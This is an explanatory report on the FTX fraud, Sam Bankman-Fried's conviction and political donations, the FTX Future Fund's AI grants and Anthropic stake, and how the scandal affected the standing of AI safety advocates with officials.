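# The FTX Collapse and the Standing of AI Safety Advocates with Policymakers

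## What FTX, effective altruism and reputational contagion are

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, a business where customers buy, sell and store digital currencies. Sam Bankman-Fried founded it in 2019, and for a time it was the second largest in the world. It went bankrupt in November 2022 with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing, and a year later a jury convicted him of fraud. Bankman-Fried was also the best-known donor to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and whose priorities include preventing catastrophes from artificial intelligence. His ties to EA made the fraud a problem for AI policy too. AI safety advocates are the people and groups who press governments to act on severe risks from advanced AI. Many have ties to EA through funding, staff or stated belief, and some took grants that Bankman-Fried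 financed, while others have no connection to the movement. Since the collapse, officials have on several occasions distrusted advocates linked to EA, partly because of FTX.

### The fraud and the court case

Bankman-Fried controlled two companies that customers were supposed to regard as separate: FTX, which held their deposits, and Alameda Research, a trading firm he had run since 2017 that made its own trades. He falsely told customers that FTX kept their deposits safe and apart from the company's assets, and that Alameda had no special privileges on the exchange. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*, he had colleagues alter FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw almost unlimited amounts. The customers' money then went into investments, real estate, political contributions and the repayment of Alameda's loans. To hide the shortfall,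 he had false financial statements prepared for lenders, gave investors inflated revenue figures for FTX, and backdated contracts.

The scheme could last only while Alameda's bets held their value and most customers left their money on FTX. In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates, the crypto market crashed, and Alameda's net asset value fell from $40 billion to $10 billion, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's case summary, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026). Customers lost confidence and rushed to withdraw their money. By the end of November FTX had replaced its chief executive and filed for bankruptcy. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to the trial judge's figures reported in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026).

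Prosecutors indicted Bankman-Fried in December 2022. After a one-month trial in 2023, a jury convicted him on all seven counts, two of wire fraud and five of conspiracy. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison on March 28, 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years in Prison for FTX Fraud* (2024). The term was half what prosecutors had wanted. Kaplan also ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. He said Bankman-Fried's name was now "pretty much mud around the world," according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Fallen crypto mogul Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison*.

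Bankman-Fried appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. He argued that FTX had always been solvent and was only short of cash when the withdrawals came, and that Kaplan had wrongly stopped him from showing the jury that his investments were sound. Some of them did pay off. He had put $500 million into the AI developer Anthropic, and Courthouse News reports his argument that the stake was later worth between $1 billion and $1.4 billion. Molly White writes in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*, a post in her crypto industry newsletter, that this investment in particular contributed substantially to repaying FTX's customers.

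On June 12, 2026, the three judges rejected Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal, relying partly on *Kousisis v. United States*. Under that 2025 Supreme Court decision, a person who uses a material lie to obtain someone's money commits fraud even if he doesn't intend the victim to end up poorer. On that reading, the later price of Anthropic shares has no bearing on guilt. According to the ruling's central passage, quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), FTX defrauded its customers once their deposits went to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money."

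The defendants in the Second Circuit's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026) are Bankman-Fried, Gary Wang, Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh and Ryan Salame. No charity, EA organization or AI safety group is among them.

Bankman-Fried has few ways left to undo the verdict. Kaplan refused him a new trial in April 2026. In June he applied for a presidential pardon, which the Justice Department's website listed as pending on June 8, Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried formally files for pardon*. A White House spokesperson referred her to President Trump's remark in January that he had no plans to grant one. Oddly, Bankman-Fried asked for a "pardon after completion of sentence", which, White explains, would restore rights such as voting but would not shorten his time in prison. He had spent more than a year courting conservatives, including in an unauthorized prison interview with the broadcaster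 Tucker Carlson. Fortune (2026) judged that his past as one of Joe Biden's biggest donors and the crypto industry's dislike of him still counted against him with the administration. His other remaining route was the Supreme Court, which he petitioned in September 2026. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, he asks whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in a trial of this kind and whether the $11 billion forfeiture is constitutional.

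### Effective altruism and its turn to AI

Effective altruists began by complaining that donors to ordinary charities seldom ask how much good a dollar does. They proposed comparing causes by measured results and giving where the results were best. Even hostile observers grant that this did some good. In *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, an essay written while the fraud was still an allegation, the philosophers Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò and Joshua Stein credit the movement with real improvements, including its support for global health and for unconditional cash transfers to poor people.

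Some effective altruists reason that if a child's life counts the same wherever she is born, it also counts the same whenever she is born. People who accept this, and conclude that protecting the distant future should be a priority, call their view longtermism. Effective altruists also tend to multiply the size of a benefit by its probability, which can make even a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction look very valuable. With about eight billion people alive, a program that cut that risk by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, without counting future people. The more future generations one counts, the larger the figure. Advanced AI, which some researchers think could escape human control, became a leading candidate for spending to reduce this risk.

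Both inputs to that calculation are open to dispute. Nobody can measure how much a given grant changes the odds of extinction, and many people doubt that those not yet born have an equal claim on today's money. But the case for working on AI safety doesn't depend on longtermism. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years can support the work out of concern only for people now alive, and many AI safety advocates outside EA make this argument.

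In 2021 Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-linked funder, gave $80 million to the study of risks from advanced AI, its second-largest sum for any issue that year. Táíwò and Stein compare this with the $30 million it gave to the Against Malaria Foundation, a bed net charity, and note that malaria killed 627,000 people in 2020. The comparison is less damning than they make it sound, since it sets a whole field of work against a single charity. But their objection to the priority itself doesn't depend on the figures. They think it dubious to weigh people who are sick today against a speculative future at all, and they suspect that longtermism appeals to technology billionaires because it makes their enthusiasms seem scientific.

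Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was never part of FTX and got its money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The public, however, came to know effective altruism through Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX.

Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he met William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. MacAskill suggested "earning to give", which means taking the best-paid work one can find in order to donate more. Táíwò and Stein relate that Bankman-Fried went into securities trading on this advice, then worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations, before he started FTX. They put his fortune at $16 billion just before the fraud came to light, which made him by far the richest person in the movement. He was useful to the movement as an example as well as a donor, because his career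 seemed to prove that earning to give worked. He also set up the FTX Foundation and the FTX Future Fund, which made grants to AI safety and other long-term causes in 2022. Prominent effective altruists, including MacAskill, staffed both.

Bankman-Fried was famous well beyond philanthropy. FTX advertised during the Super Bowl, the football star Tom Brady and the comedian Larry David endorsed it, and Bankman-Fried testified before Congress. For many people who had never read moral philosophy, including officials, he was probably the first effective altruist they could name. Táíwò and Stein contend that FTX benefited too, because his reputation for altruism helped it attract investors and distract from descriptions of his business that sounded to insiders like a Ponzi scheme. They do not measure how much it helped.

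### How distrust spreads to people who did nothing wrong

Reputational contagion is a loss of trust in people or groups who did no wrong, because observers associate them with someone who did. The association can come from a shared name, which lets an observer connect the wrongdoer and the bystander without knowing anything else about either. Where the name is a weaker link, perceived similarity can have the same effect, as when two groups share funders, vocabulary or former staff. Contagion also requires that observers cannot check each group separately, or find it too much trouble, and so judge a group by its associations.

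In a 2009 article on "undeserved loss", Stefan Jonsson, Henrich Greve and Takako Fujiwara-Greve found this effect among Swedish savers. After a scandal at the insurer Skandia, savers also pulled money out of mutual funds run by companies that had no part in it, especially companies that resembled Skandia.

All three conditions held for EA-linked advocates at the end of 2022. Bankman-Fried had publicly called himself an effective altruist. The groups that worked on AI risk often shared donors and staff, and they made similar arguments. A congressional aide who gets a visit from a think tank has neither the time nor the means to audit it, and might easily lump together a group that had taken FTX money, a group funded by Open Philanthropy, and a university researcher with no tie to either.

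Lumping them together is sometimes reasonable, because misconduct by one member can be evidence about the rest. Táíwò and Stein argue that effective altruists had built a culture that invited capture by the rich, with Bankman-Fried as the worst result. They also argue that fraud at a crypto company was far likelier than the remote catastrophes effective altruists claim to be able to manage, so missing it should lower confidence in their other predictions. This second argument is weaker. Investors who put $1.7 billion into FTX also missed the fraud, as did Alameda's lenders, although both had money at stake and received financial statements, albeit false ones. The episode does support a narrower doubt about how carefully the movement vetted a donor it had come to depend on. That doubt is fair when it concerns the people who took his money or ran his foundations. It has little force against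 Open Philanthropy, and none against an advocate whom neither he nor the movement ever paid.

Political reactions to FTX are harder to interpret than the Swedish savers' withdrawals. A saver who withdraws money from a fund loses out if the decision is wrong, so the withdrawal is good evidence of what the saver believed. An official who invokes Bankman-Fried may have nothing to lose. If the official already opposed AI regulation, or disliked the movement's donors for party reasons, FTX is a convenient argument, and mentioning it in a speech doesn't show that it changed anybody's mind.

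### Three questions to put to each case

If an official's letter or speech mentions FTX or Bankman-Fried, that is direct evidence that the official had the fraud in mind. One that attacks only effective altruism is harder to interpret. The collapse made the movement notorious, so the term may remind some listeners of the scandal. But critics also objected to longtermism and to the influence of the movement's donors, for reasons that would hold even if FTX had never existed. When officials didn't mention FTX, it is safer to assume that it was at most in the background, unless other evidence connects it.

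Apart from the link to FTX, officials may object that a private funder pays people who write public policy, that speculative dangers draw attention away from present harms, or that strict rules would favor the largest companies. Each objection can be right or wrong on its own evidence, and cutting ties with Bankman-Fried would not resolve any of them. Returning an FTX grant, for example, does not address a complaint about a group's other donors. When an official's stated complaint is specific and checkable, it deserves more weight than the FTX link in explaining the official's distrust.

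The hardest question is whether the decision plausibly changed because of the association, since the answer depends on what the same officials would have done without FTX. Timing can help answer it. If an office met regularly with a group until November 2022 and then stopped, the collapse is a plausible cause. If a senator voted against AI rules both before and after the collapse, and only added Bankman-Fried's name to the second speech, the fraud probably did not change the vote. Comparing advocates also helps. If officials turn away EA-linked advocates but keep working with others who ask for the same rules, the tie to the movement is part of the reason, though it may count against them for reasons other than FTX.

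## Bankman-Fried's political donations

Bankman-Fried was already a large political donor two years before FTX failed. In the 2020 election he gave $5.6 million to Future Forward, a super PAC that supported Joe Biden, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates. For the 2022 midterms he gave $27 million to Protect Our Future, a super PAC he launched that January, and $13 million to candidates and other political groups, according to the Washington Times (2022). His spending on lobbying in Washington rose from $50,000 in 2021 to $640,000 in 2022. By the time FTX collapsed, many officials had received his money or run against candidates it supported.

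### The pandemic groups and the other gifts

Protect Our Future's one stated purpose was to elect candidates who would champion pandemic prevention. According to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2023), by the end of 2022 the PAC had taken in $28,530,613 and spent $24,246,046 on independent expenditures, meaning ads, mail and canvassing bought without coordinating with the candidates. Nearly all the money came from Bankman-Fried. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, gave $1 million, and all the spending went into Democratic primaries for the House, according to FactCheck.org's profile, *Protect Our Future PAC*.

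The super PAC Protect Our Future worked alongside Guarding Against Pandemics, a group run by his brother Gabe that lobbied Congress and endorsed candidates. VanderHart (2022), in *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district?*, calls Guarding Against Pandemics a dark-money group, meaning one that may keep its donors secret, though it stated openly that Sam was a major funder. Protect Our Future considered the group's endorsements when deciding where to buy ads, and its president, Michael Sadowsky, had been a strategist at the group. Gabe told VanderHart that in Congress "everyone is supportive but few people champion it", which explains why the brothers wanted to elect champions. Sam said on a podcast that he did this in primaries because candidates and groups spend little on them, so a donor with an opinion can have a large effect.

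Among the gifts not labeled as pandemic-related, InfluenceWatch lists $6 million to House Majority PAC, the super PAC closest to then-House Speaker Nancy Pelosi; $1 million to its Senate counterpart; and $2 million to GMI PAC, a crypto industry committee.

Both parties had reason to be embarrassed by donations from FTX executives. Bankman-Fried's gifts in his own name went mostly to Democrats. After the collapse he claimed to have given Republicans just as much through dark money, as Fortune (2023) reported. Nobody can check the amount, because the groups that would have received it don't publish their donors. There is better evidence that he hid such gifts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2023), filed that February, alleged that he preferred to keep contributions to Republicans "dark" and did not want his name attached to Republican candidates. Ryan Salame, co-chief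 executive of FTX's Bahamian affiliate, gave to Republicans openly. He financed a super PAC called American Dream, whose winning candidates included Katie Britt in Alabama, Ted Budd in North Carolina and John Boozman in Arkansas, according to The Intercept (2022).

### Carrick Flynn's primary in Oregon

Almost half of Protect Our Future's independent expenditures went into one race, the May 2022 Democratic primary in Oregon's new 6th congressional district. The PAC backed Carrick Flynn, who had never run for office. Flynn grew up poor in Vernonia, Oregon, and was homeless for a time after a flood destroyed his family's house. He went to the University of Oregon on a scholarship and then to Yale Law School. He later spent years studying the risks and benefits of advanced AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization that VanderHart describes as an affiliate of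 the Centre for Effective Altruism, and worked as a researcher at Georgetown University.

Flynn had also worked on pandemics since 2015. He helped write a prevention policy that ended up in a White House proposal, and he said a key reason he ran was that Congress had stripped it from the 2021 infrastructure bill. He put pandemic prevention first among his priorities, but his website listed it below tech jobs, universal health care and bipartisanship. The super PAC's ads praised him as a friend to seniors and a job creator. Neither his stated priorities nor the ads VanderHart describes concerned AI.

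Flynn said he had never talked to Bankman-Fried or to anyone at the super PAC, and the law barred him from coordinating with it. But he and Bankman-Fried both had ties to effective altruism. Flynn's wife worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2017 and 2018, when Bankman-Fried also worked there briefly. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Flynn's former boss at Oxford, was making biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he urged readers of an effective altruism forum to give Flynn the legal maximum of $5,800 if they thought his victory would do more good than $50 million in donations. Snyder-Beattie thought it easily would, since Congress had spent almost $5 trillion the year before. He wrote little about Oregon and judged the race by the movement's usual method of weighing benefits by their probability.

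Published totals for the super PAC's spending on Flynn differ because only some include its spending against Andrea Salinas, a state representative and his strongest rival. According to ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*, which compiles the committee's reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), it spent $10,452,690 in support of Flynn. It also spent $935,705 on ads and mail against Salinas in the last week before the vote. The combined total of $11.4 million is the better measure of what the committee spent to win the seat, since both kinds of spending had the same aim. Two other super PACs also helped Flynn.

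| Committee | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Our Future | Supporting Flynn | $10,452,690 |
| Protect Our Future | Opposing Salinas | $935,705 |
| House Majority PAC | Ads for Flynn | About $1 million |
| Justice Unites Us | Canvassing for Flynn | $846,581 |
| Total | | About $13.2 million |

ProPublica's *Oregon’s 6th District House Race* gives a much higher figure for House Majority PAC, $2,480,368, but that includes its autumn ads against the Republican nominee. Flynn's own campaign raised $1,147,786, according to ProPublica's *Carrick Flynn For Oregon*.

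Bankman-Fried had put money into all three committees, but voters couldn't easily have known it. Justice Unites Us presented itself as supporting Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in politics, yet it had spent money on only one candidate, Flynn, who is white. Because it began spending in April, it didn't have to name its donor until May 20, three days after the primary. Justice Unites Us PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2022), filed that day, lists the donor as Protect Our Care, a health care advocacy organization. Protect Our Care told reporters it knew nothing about the donation. The committee then amended the report to name Protect Our Future and called the first version a "typo", according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn*.

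Local Democrats had complained quietly about the ads all spring. Matt West, another candidate, had filed a complaint alleging that Flynn gave the super PAC special access to campaign footage, which Flynn's campaign denied. Criticism grew much louder on April 11, when it emerged that House Majority PAC, which rarely takes sides in primaries, was also backing Flynn. Six of his rivals condemned the decision in a joint statement. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon called it "flat-out wrong". Representative Ruben Gallego, who chaired the Congressional Hispanic Caucus's campaign committee, objected that the party was propping up Flynn against Salinas, a Latina candidate. Loretta Smith, a Black former county commissioner who was also running, accused party leaders of taking Black voters for granted and attacked "dark money billionaires".

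Many in Oregon suspected that House Majority PAC had backed Flynn in exchange for money from Bankman-Fried. The PAC said only that backing Flynn was a step toward a Democratic majority. Willamette Week's report that Bankman-Fried had given the PAC $6 million made the suspicion more plausible but did not prove it, since many donors who want a Democratic House give to the PAC.

Salinas won the primary on May 17 with about twice Flynn's vote. She had told Jaquiss that she had raised less than $600,000 as of early April (*Independent Expenditures for Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Approach $6 Million*). She won the seat in November, although Bankman-Fried's committee had attacked her in his most expensive effort in electoral politics.

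All of this happened six months before anyone outside FTX knew of the fraud. The critics objected to the size and secrecy of the money, and to a party committee taking sides. None of the statements VanderHart quotes mentioned AI or blamed effective altruism, although his article explained the connection to both.

### The straw donors

US law forbids straw donations, in which a person gives someone else's money under his own name. It also forbids companies to contribute to federal candidates and limits how much one person may give to each. Bankman-Fried's scheme broke all three rules, according to the February indictment. The indictment refers to the two straw donors only as co-conspirators, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Information* against Salame identifies them as Salame and Singh.

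Bankman-Fried and his associates first chose whose name to put on a donation, using Singh's for gifts to the left and Salame's for gifts to Republicans. A political consultant told Singh that he would be "the center left face of our spending". When the group decided to give at least $1 million to a super PAC that appeared linked to LGBTQ causes, Singh was uncomfortable putting his name on the donation, but he went along.

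From about March 2022 they arranged the payments in an encrypted group chat called "Donation Processing", which was set to delete messages automatically. Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, wired money from accounts that held FTX customers' deposits to the executive's personal bank account, and the executive quickly sent it on to the campaign. Alameda's books recorded the wires as "loans" or "expenses", but most of the supposed loans had no written agreement, interest or collateral. The campaigns saw only the executive's name, so they reported false information to the FEC.

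Shortly before the midterms, Bankman-Fried had an employee change the donor name on a $107,000 gift to the New York State Democratic Committee from his own to Singh's. In dozens of cases, giving under other people's names let him exceed the cap on donations to a candidate he had already supported. Prosecutors counted over 300 unlawful contributions, worth tens of millions of dollars. As FTX was failing, Singh told Bankman-Fried he was worried about the "maybe 80m" that had passed through Singh's account for donations and other purposes. Singh proposed a backdated crypto sale to cancel the debt, but FTX collapsed before they could carry it out.

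Singh pleaded guilty in February 2023 to fraud and campaign finance charges and testified against Bankman-Fried at the trial. In October 2024 Judge Kaplan sentenced him to time served. Salame did not cooperate. He pleaded guilty in September 2023 to conspiring to make unlawful political contributions and to running an unlicensed money transmitting business, and he admitted to $10 million in contributions he had falsely labeled as loans, according to Blockworks' *Former FTX exec Ryan Salame pleads guilty weeks before Bankman-Fried's trial*. He received 90 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former FTX Executive Ryan Salame Sentenced To 90 Months In Prison*.

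Estimates of the total political spending vary. Roll Call found more than $71 million in campaign records for Bankman-Fried and other FTX executives over the two years before the midterms. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers put the companies' political donations at $93 million. Prosecutors cited an internal Alameda spreadsheet that recorded over $100 million. The higher totals may include gifts to groups that don't disclose their donors, which would fit Bankman-Fried's claim about Republicans, but no public record shows how much of the difference those gifts account for. Prosecutors alleged in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (August 2023) that stolen customer money helped to fund over $100 million in contributions. Customers' deposits were mixed with Alameda's other money, and nobody has published a figure for the customers' share of the contributions.

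No jury decided whether Bankman-Fried himself broke campaign finance law. Prosecutors included a campaign finance count in their first indictment, in December 2022, but the warrant on which the Bahamas extradited him did not list it. According to Unchained, prosecutors called this an "inadvertent omission" and left it to the Bahamian government to decide whether to object. In July 2023, that government told them it had not extradited him on the count. An extradition treaty normally limits a trial to the charges for which the person was extradited, so prosecutors dropped the count, Newsday (2023) reported.

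A new indictment followed three weeks later. All seven counts concerned fraud or money laundering, so Blockworks' *New indictment alleges Sam Bankman-Fried gave more than $100M to politicians* was not quite right that he once again faced campaign finance charges. Prosecutors used the donations as evidence of where the customers' money had gone and how he had hidden its source. In December 2023, they decided against a second trial on the remaining charges. The guilty pleas of Singh and Salame established the straw-donor scheme itself.

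### Refunds and the estate's claims

Within weeks of the bankruptcy, recipients began to give up the money. The three main national committees of the Democratic Party said they would return more than $1 million between them. Some politicians gave the money to charity instead. Becca Balint of Vermont, newly elected to the House, said she would donate the $2,900 that Bankman-Fried had given her campaign.

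FTX's new managers had a duty to collect as much as they could for its creditors, who gained nothing when recipients of donations gave the money to charity. In December 2022, the managers warned recipients that passing the money on would not protect them from a clawback, in which a bankrupt company's estate recovers money the company paid out before it failed. In February 2023, they wrote confidentially to politicians and political committees, asking for repayment by the end of the month and reserving the right to sue for the money with interest. The estate also had a claim on the donors. As part of his plea, Salame agreed to pay $5 million to FTX's debtors, the bankrupt companies, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Exec Salame to Forfeit $1.5 Billion*.

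Refunds could recover only part of the money. A candidate can return a contribution to the campaign, but not money that a super PAC has spent on ads. Protect Our Future had $334,468 left at the end of 2022, about 1 percent of what it had raised. Flynn's campaign had closed its accounts in July with nothing in them. A politician could therefore truthfully report returning all of Bankman-Fried's contributions even if his super PAC had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on ads for the same campaign.

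### What the money was for

Bankman-Fried and his staff said the purpose of Protect Our Future was pandemic prevention, and the record partly supports this. Guarding Against Pandemics existed two years before the super PAC and had a specific policy agenda. Flynn, the candidate who received the most money, had worked on pandemic prevention for years. He had no record on crypto, so he would have been a strange choice if crypto had been the only aim.

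But crypto was clearly an aim of the wider spending. Prosecutors alleged that Bankman-Fried gave to candidates who could help pass laws favorable to FTX or to his "personal agenda". Salame wrote in a private message to a confidant that the gifts to both parties were meant "to weed out anti crypto dems for pro crypto dems", and to do the same among Republicans. The two purposes could also support each other. Whatever Bankman-Fried had intended, a representative who owed her seat to a pandemic committee would know who had funded the committee when a crypto bill came up.

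Neither the election filings nor the indictments list AI as a purpose of any contribution. Bankman-Fried cared about AI and funded work on it, but through the FTX Future Fund, not his political committees. The donations had two indirect connections to AI. Flynn would have brought years of work on AI governance to the House, which was presumably part of his appeal to an effective altruist. Gabe Bankman-Fried also co-hosted a fundraiser for Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly candidate who later sponsored the state's AI safety law. Bores was one of many candidates the brothers helped in 2022, and nothing in the public record connects the fundraiser with AI.

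### What officials could infer about AI safety advocates

An official who traced Bankman-Fried's political donations in late 2022 would have learned almost nothing about AI safety advocates. Most of them had no part in Protect Our Future, and the committee was not asking Congress for anything on AI, so it would have been wrong to conclude that advocates had bought votes or seats with FTX customers' deposits.

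Bankman-Fried had presented himself as a donor with a public-spirited cause while he lobbied for rules that would suit his company. After that, officials had good reason to ask any group with a rich patron and a worthy cause who funded it and what else the patron wanted from the government. For AI safety groups, the answers depended on the funder, and an honest group could give them by publishing its accounts.

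The other suspicion concerned effective altruists in particular and did not depend on the fraud. In Oregon, people tied to the movement by their work or beliefs had backed a friend and former colleague for Congress because they thought his seat could benefit the world, and had paid little attention to the people he would represent. Snyder-Beattie openly and lawfully asked for ordinary donations, which is very different from moving millions through a committee with a misleading name. Still, a politician who had spent years earning a local following could reasonably resent this approach, and could expect the same from EA-linked advocates who came to talk about AI.

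The donations also suggest a way to test whether Bankman-Fried's disgrace hurt the causes he supported. He presented his political giving as support for pandemic prevention. If officials had punished causes for their place in his political spending, pandemic prevention lobbyists should have lost more trust than AI safety advocates. If AI safety advocates lost more, the donations alone would not explain it. More likely causes would be the shared label of effective altruism, the grants, or disputes about AI policy.

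## The AI safety groups that took FTX money

The FTX Future Fund listed AI among its purposes, which Bankman-Fried's political committees did not, and FTX also bought a large stake in the AI developer Anthropic. This money tied AI safety groups to the fraud more directly than any campaign donation did. If officials distrusted advocates mainly because of FTX, they should have distrusted the groups that took its money more than groups that only belonged to the same movement as Bankman-Fried.

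### What the Future Fund paid for

The FTX Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022. Its staff planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought they could spend as much as $1 billion. In its first public accounting, in the middle of the year, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of these and about $20 million, or 15 percent of the money. Projects to build up effective altruism got $34 million, and work on pandemics and other biological risks got $30 million.

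| How the fund chose recipients | All grants | Value | AI grants | Value of AI grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff choice | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| Total (rounded separately) | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

Most of the AI recipients got their money through regranting. The fund gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars and let them propose recipients. Staff screened the proposals for conflicts of interest and possible harm, usually within 72 hours. The fund did not publish the regrantors' names. About two-thirds of all regrants were under $50,000. More than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 went to university students for summer research, mostly on AI safety, and these students may never have dealt with Bankman-Fried.

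The larger AI grants mainly funded technical work. Ought, a research nonprofit, got $5 million to build an AI research assistant, and Cornell University got $1.5 million for the mathematician Lionel Levine's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Little went to people who advise governments. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group in Washington, got $1 million for three years of work on high-skill immigration and AI policy. The fund also gave $35,000 for a retreat on governing AI.

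The totals kept growing until the collapse. The Future Fund put its awards at $160 million as of September 1 (Kahn, 2022). The New York Times then reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, an item in the education company DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, breaks that figure down into $500 million for Anthropic and $30 million that the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety. About 94 percent of the money was therefore a single purchase of Anthropic shares. The grants came to perhaps $30 million and went mostly to researchers, but an official who saw only the total might have pictured a lobby with half a billion dollars behind it.

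### How an innocent recipient can owe money

The Future Fund's directors and advisers all resigned in the week that FTX filed for bankruptcy. Fortune (2022) reported that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that funded it and did not expect it to honor most of its current grants. Grantees now worried that promised money might never arrive and that money they had already received could be clawed back.

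Under US bankruptcy law, a recipient that did nothing wrong can still face a clawback. The estate can recover a payment that the failing company made to cheat its creditors. It can also recover a payment made while the company was insolvent, regardless of intent, if the company got too little in return. A recipient that acted in good faith may keep the payment up to the value it gave in exchange. That protects a supplier that delivered goods at a fair price, but a charity usually gives nothing in exchange for a gift.

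Federal law lets a bankruptcy estate try to recover certain payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy, and the state laws it can also use generally cover four years. The Future Fund opened less than nine months before FTX failed, so all its grants fell within both periods. An estate normally has two years after the filing to sue, so grantees were uncertain until late 2024 whether they would be sued.

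The size of a grant mattered as much as the legal merit of recovering it. When FTX's lawyers asked the court to approve a settlement with the American arm of Effective Ventures, a large EA charity, they argued that suing the many smaller recipients to whom it had passed on FTX money would cost more than it recovered. They also acknowledged that these second-hand recipients might have extra defenses. Habryka, whose own organization had received FTX money, started a discussion of the filing on an effective altruism forum, where a commenter pointed out the lawyers' argument about cost. The cost of suing presumably also protected most of the students and independent researchers whom the fund had paid directly.

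### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center is a California nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. It received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation in 2022 and disclosed the grant soon after the collapse. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), it said it believed the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It promised to set aside the full sum and return it once it knew whom to pay.

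The center said this was an easy decision because it had not spent most of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. (Open Philanthropy also gave it $1.25 million that November.) The center thought the moral question was harder for groups that had already spent the money, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started, and had poor prospects of raising more. This was a fair concession, since a small group that had hired staff with an FTX grant could have repaid it only by dismissing them or by spending another donor's gift.

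The center also reserved the right to change its mind if the customers got their money back. By February 2024 that had become likely. According to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024), the estate had recovered far more than expected, partly because its lawyers and accountants had reconstructed FTX's records and partly because crypto prices had rebounded. The center still returned the grant that year, minus its legal and administrative expenses.

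### The Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, received about five times as much from FTX, at least $6.5 million between May and September 2022. The center was also much better known in politics. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

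FTX's new managers were trying to trace money that had left the company before the bankruptcy, and they asked the Center for AI Safety for a voluntary accounting. They spoke with the center by phone in August 2023 and exchanged emails in early October, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*. On October 25 they asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for a subpoena compelling the center to hand over information about the payments and any contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The managers said in their motion that the center had rejected their requests, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*.

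A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a claim for repayment or an accusation that the center knew of the fraud. A recipient that expects a repayment claim has good legal reasons to give information only under a court order, so the refusal is weak evidence of anything worse than caution.

Even so, the two groups' ties to FTX became public in very different ways. The Alignment Research Center announced its grant together with a plan to return it. Eleven months after the bankruptcy, the press learned from the Center for AI Safety's opponent in a court dispute how much the center had received. The opponent also complained that the center would not cooperate. A suspicious official could have found much more to criticize in the second case.

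No member of Congress or regulator appears to have done so in public. That same month, October 2023, the complaint about AI advocates that was getting attention in Washington was about the Horizon fellows. Open Philanthropy helped pay to place these technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies. That money did not come from FTX.

### FTX's Anthropic stake

Unlike the two nonprofits, Anthropic sold FTX shares. It named Bankman-Fried as the lead investor when it announced the funding round in April 2022, so the tie was public from the start. Axios reported that he invested at a $3.4 billion valuation, and Unchained reported that he held the shares through an FTX subsidiary called Clifton Bay.

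The bankruptcy was much simpler for Anthropic than for the grantees because FTX had received shares in return for its $500 million. The shares had risen in value and the estate could sell them, so it had no reason to demand the money back.

Judge John Dorsey approved the sale in February 2024. Axios estimated that the stake could bring well over $2 billion, which seems to assume that FTX still owned its original share of the company. New investment had since diluted that share to about 8 percent. Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* put the likely price between $1 billion and a little over $1.4 billion, depending on the valuation of Anthropic used.

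In March the estate agreed to sell two-thirds of the stake for $884 million. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, an Abu Dhabi state investor, and others included the trading firm Jane Street and funds managed by Fidelity. The estate later sold the remaining 15 million shares at $30 each, for more than $452 million. The venture capital fund G Squared bought the largest portion, Bitcoinist reported. The two sales raised about $1.34 billion, some $840 million more than Bankman-Fried had paid.

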